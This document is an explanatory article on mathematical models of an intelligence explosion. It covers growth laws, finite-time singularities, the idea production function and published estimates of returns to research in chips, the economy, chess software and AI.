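# Intelligence explosion models in which research output raises the growth rate

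## How AI research can change its own rate of progress

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of very rapid progress in artificial intelligence, during which AI systems do the research that improves AI. Economists, computer scientists and forecasters study it with small mathematical models, often a single equation that relates the speed of progress to the level AI has already reached. Depending on one or two numbers in the equation, progress fades, stays steady or keeps accelerating. Adding a second equation for a competitor helps researchers study whether a team slightly ahead of the rest of the world would stay only slightly ahead.

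### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. The statistician Irving John Good thought this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

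Good's argument depends on repetition, which he left implicit. The philosopher Toby Ord describes it explicitly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). A first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. But every machine could build a better one without causing an explosion. Suppose the first machine gains 10 points over its designers on some scale of ability, the second gains 5 more, the third 2.5, and each later gain is half the previous one. Each machine improves on its maker, as Good supposed, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. When Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, he left out a premise about the size of successive gains.

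The philosopher David Chalmers later stated such a premise, the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in the designers' intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Eliezer Yudkowsky treated this as an open quantitative question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), asking how much additional thinking ability an AI gains by using its existing ability to improve itself.

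Yudkowsky described several positions, the most pessimistic of which he called the "intelligence fizzle". On this view, most interesting problems require exponentially more computing for each equal improvement in performance, and the easy discoveries run out early. Millions of copies of a great mathematician would then accomplish only a little more than one. A second position is based on the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades as many clever people built on their own discoveries. On this view, AI would raise the growth rate gradually, and no single system would matter much. Yudkowsky himself argued that the change would be more abrupt. Farming, science and computers all produced compounding gains, but nobody could use those gains to build a bigger brain or faster neurons, whereas an AI could use them to improve its own hardware and algorithms.

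This last point identifies a form of reinvestment that people have never had, but it gives little evidence of how large the returns are. Yudkowsky's main evidence on the returns was that human ancestors gained a great deal of ability without needing exponentially more time to evolve, though he conceded that his short version of the comparison was badly oversimplified. He ended by asking for explicit return curves that could be proved wrong by historical evidence. Much of the later modelling is an attempt to provide them.

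### The loop in its current form

Present-day writers more often describe a workforce than the single machine Good described. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they become better and faster at AI research, and the larger workforce produces still better AI systems. The loop operates weakly as soon as AI does some useful part of the work, so it does not require a machine that surpasses every human at everything.

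Much of the interest comes from the possible size of the AI research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, 10^13 tokens a day would equal the work of 20 million researchers, an estimate the group says could be off by a factor of ten either way. By comparison, frontier companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate makes the large assumption that an AI with expert research ability would need no more computing power to run than today's systems. It also does not account for how much 20 million AI researchers would interfere with one another's work.

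Feedback of this general kind has long existed in chip design, where better computer chips power the tools that engineers use to design the next ones. According to Chan and colleagues, the difference is that these tools assist people who still do most of the thinking, whereas AI could take over a growing share of the research until it does all of it. Once research is fully automated, the research workforce grows in step with AI itself.

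Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI writes better AI software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chips. Software improvements can be used soonest because they require no new factory. Most recent models therefore concern a software intelligence explosion, a dramatic acceleration from software alone while the stock of computing hardware stays roughly constant.

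AI already does part of the work of developing AI, but people are still involved. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to Anthropic's stock market filing, as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The filing does not define "contribution", as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes, and writing code is only one part of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude still lagged well behind people in choosing which goals to pursue.

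Sources define "recursive self-improvement" differently. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy. Ord uses it for everything from slight assistance to complete automation, including cases in which the gains soon die out. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

### Capability level, growth rate and doubling time

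Growth economists have long written equations in which researchers produce ideas and ideas make the economy more productive. Several recent models adapt a 1995 version by Charles Jones. Ord also mentions a little-known line of work by computer scientists, including Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec in 1999, who wrote equations for AI that speeds up progress in its own hardware. Forecasters who try to date future AI milestones now use both the economic and the computer science equations.

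Nearly all these models include a quantity A, the capability level, which in most of them measures the efficiency or quality of AI software. If A doubles in the efficiency sense, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. Real progress also produces systems that can do things no earlier system could, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how best to weigh the two kinds of improvement in one number. Ord remarks that a model built on efficiency describes a "labour explosion" and leaves out gains in intelligence. He regards it as something like a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also choose to work on intelligence.

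The growth rate, g, is the proportional increase in A per unit of time. In symbols it is (1/A) × dA/dt, where dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising. Growth is exponential when g stays constant, and A then follows the formula

A(t) = A₀ e^(gt),

where A₀ is the starting level and e is about 2.718. The doubling time is the time A takes to double. It equals ln 2 divided by g, or about 0.69/g.

If A starts at 1 and doubles every year, it reaches 1,024 after ten years. The yearly gain rises from 1 in the first year to 2 in the second, 4 in the third and 512 in the tenth, so a chart of A gets steeper over time. The growth rate stays at 0.69 per year throughout, and the process producing the growth does not change.

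### Two meanings of "exponent"

People often talk about "the exponent" of AI progress, and the word has two meanings. The first is the rate g in e^(gt). A larger g makes growth faster, but growth is still exponential. For example, if g goes from 0.69 to 1.39 per year, A doubles every six months instead of every twelve.

The second is the power p, the growth exponent, in the law

dA/dt = kA^p,

where k is a constant that sets the overall pace. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g = kA^(p−1). When p is exactly 1, A disappears from the right-hand side and g is simply k, whatever level AI has reached. When p is above 1, g rises as A rises. When p is below 1, g falls. So g tells how fast A is growing now, and p tells what will happen to g. (Ord writes r for this power. Other authors, Chan and colleagues among them, use r for the returns to research, a different quantity whose critical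 value is also 1.)

The table below shows the effect on doubling times, in months. The first doubling takes a year in every column, so an observer during that year would have trouble telling which column applied.

| Rise in A | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 to 4 | 17 | 12 | 8.5 |
| 4 to 8 | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| 8 to 16 | 34 | 12 | 4.2 |
| 16 to 32 | 48 | 12 | 3 |
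| Total | 135 | 60 | 34 |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. For p = 1.5, that factor is about 0.71, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months, and capability in the model would become infinite at the end of that period.

A single jump in the pace of progress is therefore weak evidence about p. A company that found a better research tool and then grew twice as fast might have moved to a higher k with p unchanged. Estimating p requires checking whether g keeps rising over several doublings of A, with other causes ruled out. In at least one historical case, the growth rate did rise with the level. The economist Michael Kremer, whose 1993 work Ord summarises, found that the growth rate of the human population over the last million years was roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to p = 2.

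### Why this differs from ordinary compounding

Compounding is a kind of feedback, because interest earns further interest. A savings account at 5% pays 50 on a balance of 1,000 and 100 once the balance reaches 2,000, but the rate stays at 5%. The account would resemble an intelligence explosion only if the bank raised the rate whenever the balance grew.

AI research could speed up its own progress because its output helps determine how much research gets done. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the efficiency of its software would double the number of AI researchers those computers could run. If twice as many researchers did twice the work, and each doubling of efficiency were no harder than the last, the next doubling would take half as long, and the one after that a quarter as long.

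The next doubling is probably harder, though. Chan and colleagues cite evidence from computer hardware, agriculture and drug development that maintaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more research labour as the easier discoveries ran out. Leaving aside duplicated effort, if each doubling takes exactly twice the work of the previous one, a workforce that has also doubled needs the same time as before, and growth is exponential. If each doubling takes less than twice the work, progress accelerates; if it takes more, progress slows, even though AI is doing all the research and every improvement feeds back into the research.

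The loop can exist without making growth accelerate. In Jones's model, as Ord describes it, a constant population of researchers cannot sustain even exponential growth in technology, and technology grew exponentially only because the number of people did. Feedback from AI might only sustain exponential growth, as population growth used to. Forethought distinguishes the speed-up when AI first takes over research from what follows. The initial speed-up can be large and still give way to a slowdown if the loop is too weak.

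### Whether growth runs away, and whether a leader does

The models address two easily confused questions. The first is whether the loop keeps raising g. The second is whether the ratio between a leading team's capability and the rest of the world's keeps growing.

Acceleration and a widening lead can each occur without the other. If every research group could immediately read and use every other group's results, all of them might accelerate together, with p well above 1, and the leader would gain nothing on the rest. A lead can also widen while growth rates stay constant. If a leader's capability doubles every six months and the rest of the world's doubles every twelve, starting from the same level, then after three years the leader has reached 64 times that level and the world 8 times. The ratio between them keeps doubling every year.

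Runaway growth and a lead over rivals interact, and much of the worry about intelligence explosions comes from the combination. Ord expects faster progress to widen the capability gap between a leading AI and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely. Chan and colleagues fear that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, but they add that the spread of capabilities to others could help preserve checks on power. Forethought thinks an explosion in software alone would concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms, while one that also needed chip factories and robots would spread it across a wider industrial base. The parameter p doesn't capture these effects. A single equation for A is enough to model whether growth runs away, but modelling a lead takes at least two, along with some account of how much the followers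 learn from the leader.

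## Growth laws with and without a finite-time singularity

If the growth rate g keeps rising without limit, capability A eventually overtakes every exponential. Depending on how g rises, A either becomes infinite at a definite date, called a finite-time singularity, or stays finite at every date. It is easy to misjudge which will happen from a few years of data.

### Four laws for the growth rate

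Suppose A starts at A₀ and grows at first at the rate g₀. If g never changes, growth is exponential and A = A₀e^(g₀t).

Now suppose g rises by a fixed amount c every year, so that g = g₀ + ct. Adding up the growth over t years gives

A = A₀ exp(g₀t + ct²/2),

where exp(x) is another way of writing e^x. Once t is large the squared term dominates, and A grows roughly as the exponential of t squared. Ord gives the example of monthly growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30%. A reader of the economic models might take these for the start of a singularity. If the pattern continued, however, A would grow as about e^(0.05t²), which is finite for every t.

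The growth rate can also rise by a fixed percentage each year, as A itself does in exponential growth. Writing s for that percentage, g = g₀e^(st) and

A = A₀ exp[(g₀/s)(e^(st) − 1)].

This is double exponential growth, with one exponential inside another. In terms of A instead of time, the growth rate is g = g₀ + s ln(A/A₀), so each doubling of A adds about 0.69s to it. In suitable units of A, the law becomes dA/dt = sA ln A, or "A log A" for short.

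In the power law dA/dt = kA^p with p above 1, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by a fixed factor (about 1.41 for p = 1.5) instead of adding a fixed amount to it. The growth rate eventually rises above what repeated addition would give, by enough to produce a finite-time singularity.

### The date of the singularity in a power law

The power law makes g equal to kA^(p−1). Taking logarithms gives ln g = ln k + (p−1) ln A. Since ln A rises at the rate g, ln g must rise at the rate (p−1)g, which means that

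dg/dt = (p−1)g².

The faster A grows, the faster its growth rate rises in percentage terms. This equation is easiest to solve for 1/g, which falls at the constant speed p−1. It starts at 1/g₀ and reaches zero at

t* = 1/((p−1)g₀).

At that moment g is infinite. Before then, g = g₀/(1 − t/t*), and

A = A₀(1 − t/t*)^(−1/(p−1)),

which is infinite at t* as well. The formula for the date works from any starting moment, so the time left is always 1/((p−1)g), using the current growth rate.

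The growth rate has therefore multiplied n-fold by the time t*(1 − 1/n). It doubles after half the time to the singularity has passed, and has grown tenfold after 90% of that time and a hundredfold after 99%.

A larger p brings the singularity closer and concentrates more of the growth just before it. With p = 3 and a starting growth rate of 10% a year, the singularity comes after five years, and A reaches ten times its starting level only about 18 days before then.

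When p is below 1, the same algebra makes 1/g rise steadily, and

A = A₀(1 + (1−p)g₀t)^(1/(1−p)).

When p is below 1, the growth rate falls towards zero, but A keeps rising without limit. In the long run, A grows as the square of time when p = 0.5, linearly when p = 0, and more slowly than linearly when p is negative. With p = 0.5 and an initial growth rate of 10% a year, A quadruples in 20 years, and the growth rate halves to 5%. After a century, A is 36 times its starting level, compared with about 22,000 times at a constant 10%.

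### Four processes that start at 10% a year

The table shows four processes that all start with A = 1 and a growth rate of 10% a year, compounded continuously. The growth rate rises by 10 percentage points a year in the third column and by 20% of its current value a year in the fourth.

| Year | Constant rate | Up 10 points a year | Up 20% a year | Power law, p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
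| 10 | 2.7 | 400 | 24 | 4 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 340,000 | 14,000 | 16 |
| 19 | 6.7 | 460 million | 3.1 billion | 400 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 3.6 billion | 440 billion | infinite |

Only the power law has a singularity, which occurs at year 20. At year 10 it is not far ahead of the constant rate, and at year 19 it trails the other two accelerating processes by a factor of at least a million. It overtakes the process in the third column about three hours before the end of year 20, and the one in the fourth column in the last 16 minutes.

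A process can therefore be the fastest so far without having a singularity, and neither its level nor its growth rate at a given time shows whether it has one. At year 19, the power law and the process whose growth rate rises by 10 percentage points a year are both growing at 200% a year, and the double exponential is growing at nearly 450%. Anyone planning for the next 19 years would have more reason to worry about the two accelerating processes that never reach infinity.

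The order in the table depends on the numbers chosen, since a gain of 10 percentage points a year doubles the growth rate in the first year. If the rate rose by one percentage point a year, A would be about 4.5 at year 10 and 41 at year 19, when it would be well behind the power law. Only the power law has a finite-time singularity, regardless of which process is ahead in a given year.

### A general test

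Ord gives a test that works for laws of any shape. Write the law as dA/dt = f(A), where f is a function that stays positive. A rise of a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from A₀ to infinity is the sum of all these small times:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

If this integral converges, its value is the time at which A has a singularity. Otherwise, A remains finite at all times. Ord calls convergence the blow-up condition. For f(A) = kA^p, the integral converges exactly when p is above 1, and its value is 1/((p−1)g₀), the date found above.

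The law A log A has no finite-time singularity because the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which grows without bound. Under this law log A grows exponentially, so it doubles in a fixed time, and doubling log A is the same as squaring A. Going from 10 to 100 therefore takes as long as going from 100 to 10,000, or from 10,000 to 100 million. Reaching infinity would take infinitely many squarings of equal duration, so A stays finite at every finite time. Under the power law with p = 1.5, by contrast, the doublings shorten fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time.

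If g rises by a fixed amount each year, growth falls further short of a finite-time singularity, because f(A) is then roughly A times the square root of log A, which rises more slowly than A log A.

A growth law slightly stronger than A log A can produce a finite-time singularity. If f(A) is A(log A)², each squaring of A takes half as long as the last, so A reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord describes an endless family of laws just below the boundary. For example, multiplying A log A by log(log A) gives triple exponential growth without a singularity, but raising the log(log A) factor to any power above 1 produces one.

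Pure power laws allow no such middle ground, because every p above 1 gives a singularity. Ord complains that much of the recent modelling assumes a power law and so treats all superexponential growth as leading to a singularity. He suggests that A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers at work and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another. Their total contribution would then be proportional to A log A. He admits that growth would take this form only under narrow conditions, which duplicated work or increasingly scarce ideas could easily upset. He thinks generation time, the time one pass round the feedback loop takes, gives a stronger reason to expect superexponential growth without a singularity, because it is unlikely to shrink to zero.

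The integral runs to infinity, so no measurement over a finite range of A can show whether it converges. A process could grow slowly for a while and then speed up enough to reach a singularity, or it could accelerate for years and then stop accelerating. Ord would still count faster-than-proportional growth over some range as limited evidence for a singularity.

### From population curves to computers

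The best-known forecast of a finite-time singularity concerned people. In 1960 the Austrian-American scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues argued that humans, because they communicate and cooperate, might multiply faster as their numbers grew. They used 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). Their data closely followed the curve

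N = C/(T − t),

where N is the number of people, C is a constant and T is the date at which N becomes infinite. This is the power law with p = 2. The fit put T late in 2026, and the group named Friday, 13 November. Von Foerster didn't believe that people would really breed to infinity, Time magazine reported, and used the equation to attract attention to population growth.

About 8.3 billion people were alive when the day came, according to the United Nations estimate in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, and the UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, as the grantmaker Open Philanthropy notes in an analysis of long-run economic growth. Yet according to IBTimes UK, population began to fall behind the curve only in about 1993. For some 25 years, then, the population stayed close to the forecast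 even though its growth rate had already departed from it.

Von Foerster's curve has held up better as a description of the past than as a forecast. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko used data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth was at first exponential, then gradually accelerated, and from about 1700 followed a curve of von Foerster's type with its singularity in 2030. Open Philanthropy obtained a similar result for the world economy, where a power law with random shocks fitted output since 10,000 BCE well. The model's median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. That range covers uncertainty within the model but not the chance that the model stops applying. Growth since 1990 had already been slower than the model predicted.

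Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, applied similar mathematics to AI. At the time, the cost of computing halved about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that the speed of this progress was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the halving time would fall to two years. As costs fell further, the same money would buy more artificial scientists, who would cut costs even faster.

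His model has two equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on AI. Then

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = ac,

where a is a constant that gives the four-year doubling of x when c = 1. Combining them gives

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Once c is large, the squared term dominates and the community grows as in a power law with p = 2. Solomonoff calculated the time to the singularity for three levels of spending. With R = 1, meaning a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community, the singularity comes in between four and five years. At a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and at a hundredth a little over 21. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore makes the time to the singularity less than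 five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback rather than the spending.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec studied how much feedback a finite-time singularity requires. The title refers to the writer Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay popularised the phrase "technological singularity". Moravec let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for computer power, and assumed that each equal step in knowledge multiplies computer power by the same factor, so that V = e^W. If a fixed number of people do the research, W rises at a constant rate and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law for computer chips. If computers do the research, W rises at a rate proportional to V, and the solution is V = −1/t, with the singularity at t = 0. Moravec remarked that one unit of time before the singularity, an observer might still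 mistake the curve for an exponential.

Moravec soon decided that V = e^W was too optimistic, since new knowledge often replaces old knowledge instead of adding to its effect. He tried weaker assumptions and was surprised to find that most of them still led to a singularity. Growth was exponential when computer power rose only in proportion to knowledge, but a singularity still occurred when computer power rose with the square of knowledge.

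Moravec (2003) found in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that the singularity moves further into the future as the exponent p falls towards 1, but does not disappear while p stays above 1. If growth starts at 10% a year, as before, and p = 1.01, the singularity is 1,000 years away. After 500 years the growth rate has only doubled, to 20%, while A has multiplied by about 10^30. A singularity that remote has no practical bearing on a forecast, because any real process would have run into some limit centuries earlier. Moravec also found that x(1 + log x) gives a double exponential with no singularity, and that squaring the logarithmic factor restores the singularity. Ord's integral test explains this boundary.

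Ray Kurzweil preferred the law without a singularity. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) recounts a discussion with Moravec and Vinge in which Kurzweil argued that it was hard to justify knowledge growing in proportion to its own size raised to a power above 1. He reasoned that the internet's value to each user rises only with the logarithm of the number of users, so its total value for n users is n log n. He also found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that growth rates would come to look vertical but "will still be finite".

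Kurzweil's argument from a finite world is weaker than it seems, because it also rules out exponential and double exponential growth as permanent laws. Both exceed every finite bound if they continue long enough. The network argument holds only if AI researchers benefit from one another as internet users do, which nobody has shown.

Sandberg also criticises an earlier model in which Kurzweil derived double exponential growth. That model assumes that computing resources grow exponentially regardless of knowledge. If more knowledge also made those resources grow faster, as one would expect in a richer and more capable economy, the equations would give a finite-time singularity.

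### Why modellers expect the equations to fail first

Few people who work with these models expect anything to become infinite. Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. Only one involves infinite progress in a finite time, and few writers, if any, thought it plausible. Solomonoff wrote that infinities of this sort in science usually indicate "a breakdown of the validity of the equations". In his own model, he suspected the problem was the assumption that computing costs would keep falling exponentially, since past progress had depended on a succession of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. For the case that reached infinity in about 11 years, he predicted only that the computer science community would grow at least a hundredfold in that time.

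Sandberg points out that Newton's and Einstein's equations for gravity both contain singularities. Physicists take these to mark where a theory stops applying, and the theory remains useful elsewhere. Sandberg would likewise judge a growth model by how well it fits the past and present.

A model that predicts infinite capability at a finite time can still describe nearly all the growth up to a ceiling. In the p = 1.5 example, if capability stopped at 10,000 times its starting level, the equation would hold until about ten weeks before year 20, when it predicts infinity. With a ceiling of a million times the starting level, it would hold until the last week. Ord makes the same point about exponentials, which often fit the early part of a process that later levels off into an S-shaped curve.

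Sandberg describes work by some economists who require that knowledge never become infinite in a finite time and never have been zero at a finite date in the past. A power law with p above 1 fails the first requirement, and one with p below 1 fails the second. In the earlier example with p = 0.5, capability would have been zero 20 years before the start. Only p = 1 meets both requirements, so they guarantee exponential growth before anyone has looked at data. Sandberg replies that an abstract model of a complicated process need not hold for all time. This seems right, especially since the same requirements would rule out ordinary models of slowing growth because of what they imply about the distant past.

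The economist Robert Solow objected to singularities on more practical grounds, saying that it is one thing for a quantity to pass any limit eventually and quite another for it to do so "before Christmas". Open Philanthropy quotes this remark and suggests one reason why real output would not become infinite in a finite time. The equations treat innovation as infinitely many tiny steps that spread instantly to the whole world, whereas real inventions take time to adopt. Allowing for this delay keeps output finite, though it could still become enormous.

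The acceleration can end in a collapse or a gradual slowdown. When Open Philanthropy added natural resources to its simulation, the economy took off as before, used up the resources and collapsed. Human population growth has so far slowed gradually. Either outcome can follow the same accelerating curve, so the date t* can't be used to predict what comes afterwards.

The meaning of an infinite value also depends on what A measures. Switching from A to its logarithm can change the apparent type of growth, such as from exponential to linear. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, the standard scale for players, but Ord points out that Elo is a logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which the same progress is exponential. A singularity still occurs at the same time after the switch, because if A grows without limit, so does its logarithm.

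Other changes of scale can make the singularity disappear. If A is the average time an AI system works on some kind of task before making a mistake, A becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes. On a scale of accuracy, the same event is a score of 100%. This is physically possible, and the system may still be unable to do many other things.

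## Returns to AI research and their estimates

A power law accelerates when its growth exponent p is above 1, but nobody can measure p for fully automated research until it exists. Economists instead estimate how much progress a given amount of research effort has produced so far, then work out what would happen if AI supplied the effort.

### The idea production function

The usual starting point is an equation from Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth, which economists call an idea production function:

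dA/dt = θA^(1−β)E^λ.

Here A is the capability level, E is the amount of research labour at work, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g = θE^λ/A^β.

The exponent λ describes how the speed of progress depends on the number of researchers working at once. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ = 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

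The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as A rises. With a fixed team, each doubling of A divides A's growth rate by 2^β. If β = 0, A grows exponentially. If β = 1, the growth rate halves with each doubling, and A grows linearly. A fixed team always produces a power law with p = 1−β, so the growth rate falls over time whenever β is positive.

A growing team can make up for the rising difficulty. To hold g constant, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which means that research effort must grow at β/λ times the rate of A. The inverse of that fraction is the returns to research:

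r = λ/β.

When effort and capability both grow steadily, r is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of effort. With r = 0.5, a research field must quadruple its effort to double A. With r = 2, doubling the effort quadruples A.

### What changes under full automation

While people do the research, E depends on hiring and population. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of computers, E rises in proportion to A, the efficiency of the software. Putting this into the idea production function gives

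dA/dt = kA^(1+λ−β),

where k is a new constant. This is the power law again, with

p = 1 + λ − β.

Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ because the workforce is larger, and divides it by 2^β because research is harder. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently, if r is above 1.

Chan and colleagues also derive the result for a second kind of progress, in which developers learn to train a more capable system with the same computing power. This gives them better researchers rather than more researchers. The equation still holds if the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency. The group calls this assumption potentially questionable, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth.

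Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with a toy model. One AI writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same hardware can run two AIs. In one version, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, so the second takes six papers and the third takes 18. Although the workforce doubles each time, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. In the other version, each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The doublings then take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many would occur within eight months.

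In the idea production function, λ is 1 in both versions because two AIs write exactly twice as many papers as one. The number of papers needed rises by a factor of 2^β per doubling. That makes β about 1.58 and r about 0.63 in the first version, and β about 0.58 and r about 1.7 in the second.

Since p − 1 = β(r − 1), p exceeds 1 exactly when r does, but the two are equal only when β is 1 or both are 1. Ord's formulas use the letter r for p, so an estimate of r from the economic literature can't be put into them directly.

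### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress could accelerate using λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of central estimates for three fields of AI research. These values make r and p both about 1.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A must double about 8.5 times. The group takes 4.5 months as the length of the first doubling, from a recent estimate of how fast software improvements alone raise training efficiency. It then adds up nine doublings to avoid dealing with half of one:

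4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then A is 512 times its starting level, and progress that would have taken a year at the original pace takes about five weeks. The equation reaches its singularity about two months later, at around month 19, so the model must fail shortly after the example ends. The group presents the example as what would happen if r stayed constant and no other bottleneck appeared.

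The 17-month figure depends on the individual values of λ and β, which available data constrain much less than their ratio. If effort and capability have both grown exponentially, the historical record provides little more than two growth rates, whose ratio gives r. Any pair of exponents with that ratio fits equally well. The table varies the exponents while keeping r at 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

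| λ | β | p | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Growth rate is tenfold after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.40 | 0.29 | 1.11 | 93% | 55 months |

The first row's λ of 1.40 is hard to believe for research labour. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of research spending and staffing that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding inputs. A λ of 1 or less therefore seems more likely, and it would lengthen the example to two years or more without changing r.

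The timescale is also proportional to how long the first doubling takes. If the arrival of millions of AI researchers had already cut the doubling time to one month, the 17 months would shrink to about four. Forethought uses an older estimate for language models, in which software efficiency doubles every eight months. With that estimate, the timescale would be about 30 months.

### Falling research productivity

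Economists were estimating r in other fields long before anyone tried to estimate it for AI. Bloom, Jones and colleagues write economic growth as research productivity multiplied by the number of researchers. Across many industries and products, they found that research productivity was falling while the number of researchers was rising. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

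This is strong evidence that β is positive in chip research, but it doesn't show that r is low. An 18-fold rise in research effort over about four decades is growth of about 7% a year, while chip density grew by about 35% a year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an r of around 5, so each doubling of effort still brought about five doublings of density, even though research productivity fell enormously. Forethought cites similar figures, about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and 5 for AI chips from 2006 to 2022, but warns that both may be too high.

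Returns in the economy as a whole are much lower. The usual measure of A there is total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. According to Erdil and colleagues, US total factor productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 while research effort grew by 5.15%, a ratio of 0.27. Bloom's group obtained about 0.32 from the same data by a slightly different method, which means that research effort had to double about three times for each doubling of productivity. If AI software behaved like that, automating the research would lead to a brief burst of progress followed by a marked slowdown.

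Erdil's group then fitted the full idea production function to the American data. Productivity and the number of researchers had risen together so closely, with a correlation of 0.974, that 67 yearly observations gave about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent ones. The best fit was β = 5.4 and λ = 1.3, with r about 0.25, but the uncertainty in λ was so large that it could have been zero. In six of 100 repeated fits, λ was negative, which would mean that more research slowed progress.

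Erdil and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks more researchers drove American productivity growth must have reasons other than these data. They don't argue that λ is zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity, and hardly anyone believes that. People who estimate r usually assume that effort causes progress and measure only the strength of the effect.

### Chess programs

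For software, the best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved since 2013. Its developers measure how much stronger each version is. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have produced the same improvement, which gave them 255 measurements of A. They measured effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, where volunteers try out proposed changes.

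Effort and progress rose less closely together here than in the national data, so the group could estimate both exponents. It found λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 for r. The threshold of 1 is a little more than one standard error away, so the data do not rule out accelerating returns. Effort's effect on progress was statistically significant this time, but the group warns that volunteers may work harder when improvements seem close, which would distort the estimate.

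If AI research had exactly these exponents and AI did all of it, p would be about 0.92, and each doubling would take 6% longer than the one before. The growth rate would halve only after about 12 doublings, by which time A would have risen nearly 4,000-fold. The growth rate would fall so slowly that r = 0.83 and r = 1 would be hard to tell apart for years.

Dividing the growth rate of progress by the growth rate of effort works as an estimate of r when both have settled into steady exponential growth. Otherwise the result can be far off, particularly when λ is small. For the chess engine Stockfish, efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the better estimate.

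Stockfish may not resemble AI research. Fishtest counts experiments run on computers rather than hours of thought, and chess has a clear measure of success that most AI research lacks. In 2020, a single idea, using a small neural network to judge positions, also produced a sudden jump in strength that a smooth equation fits poorly.

### Estimates for AI software

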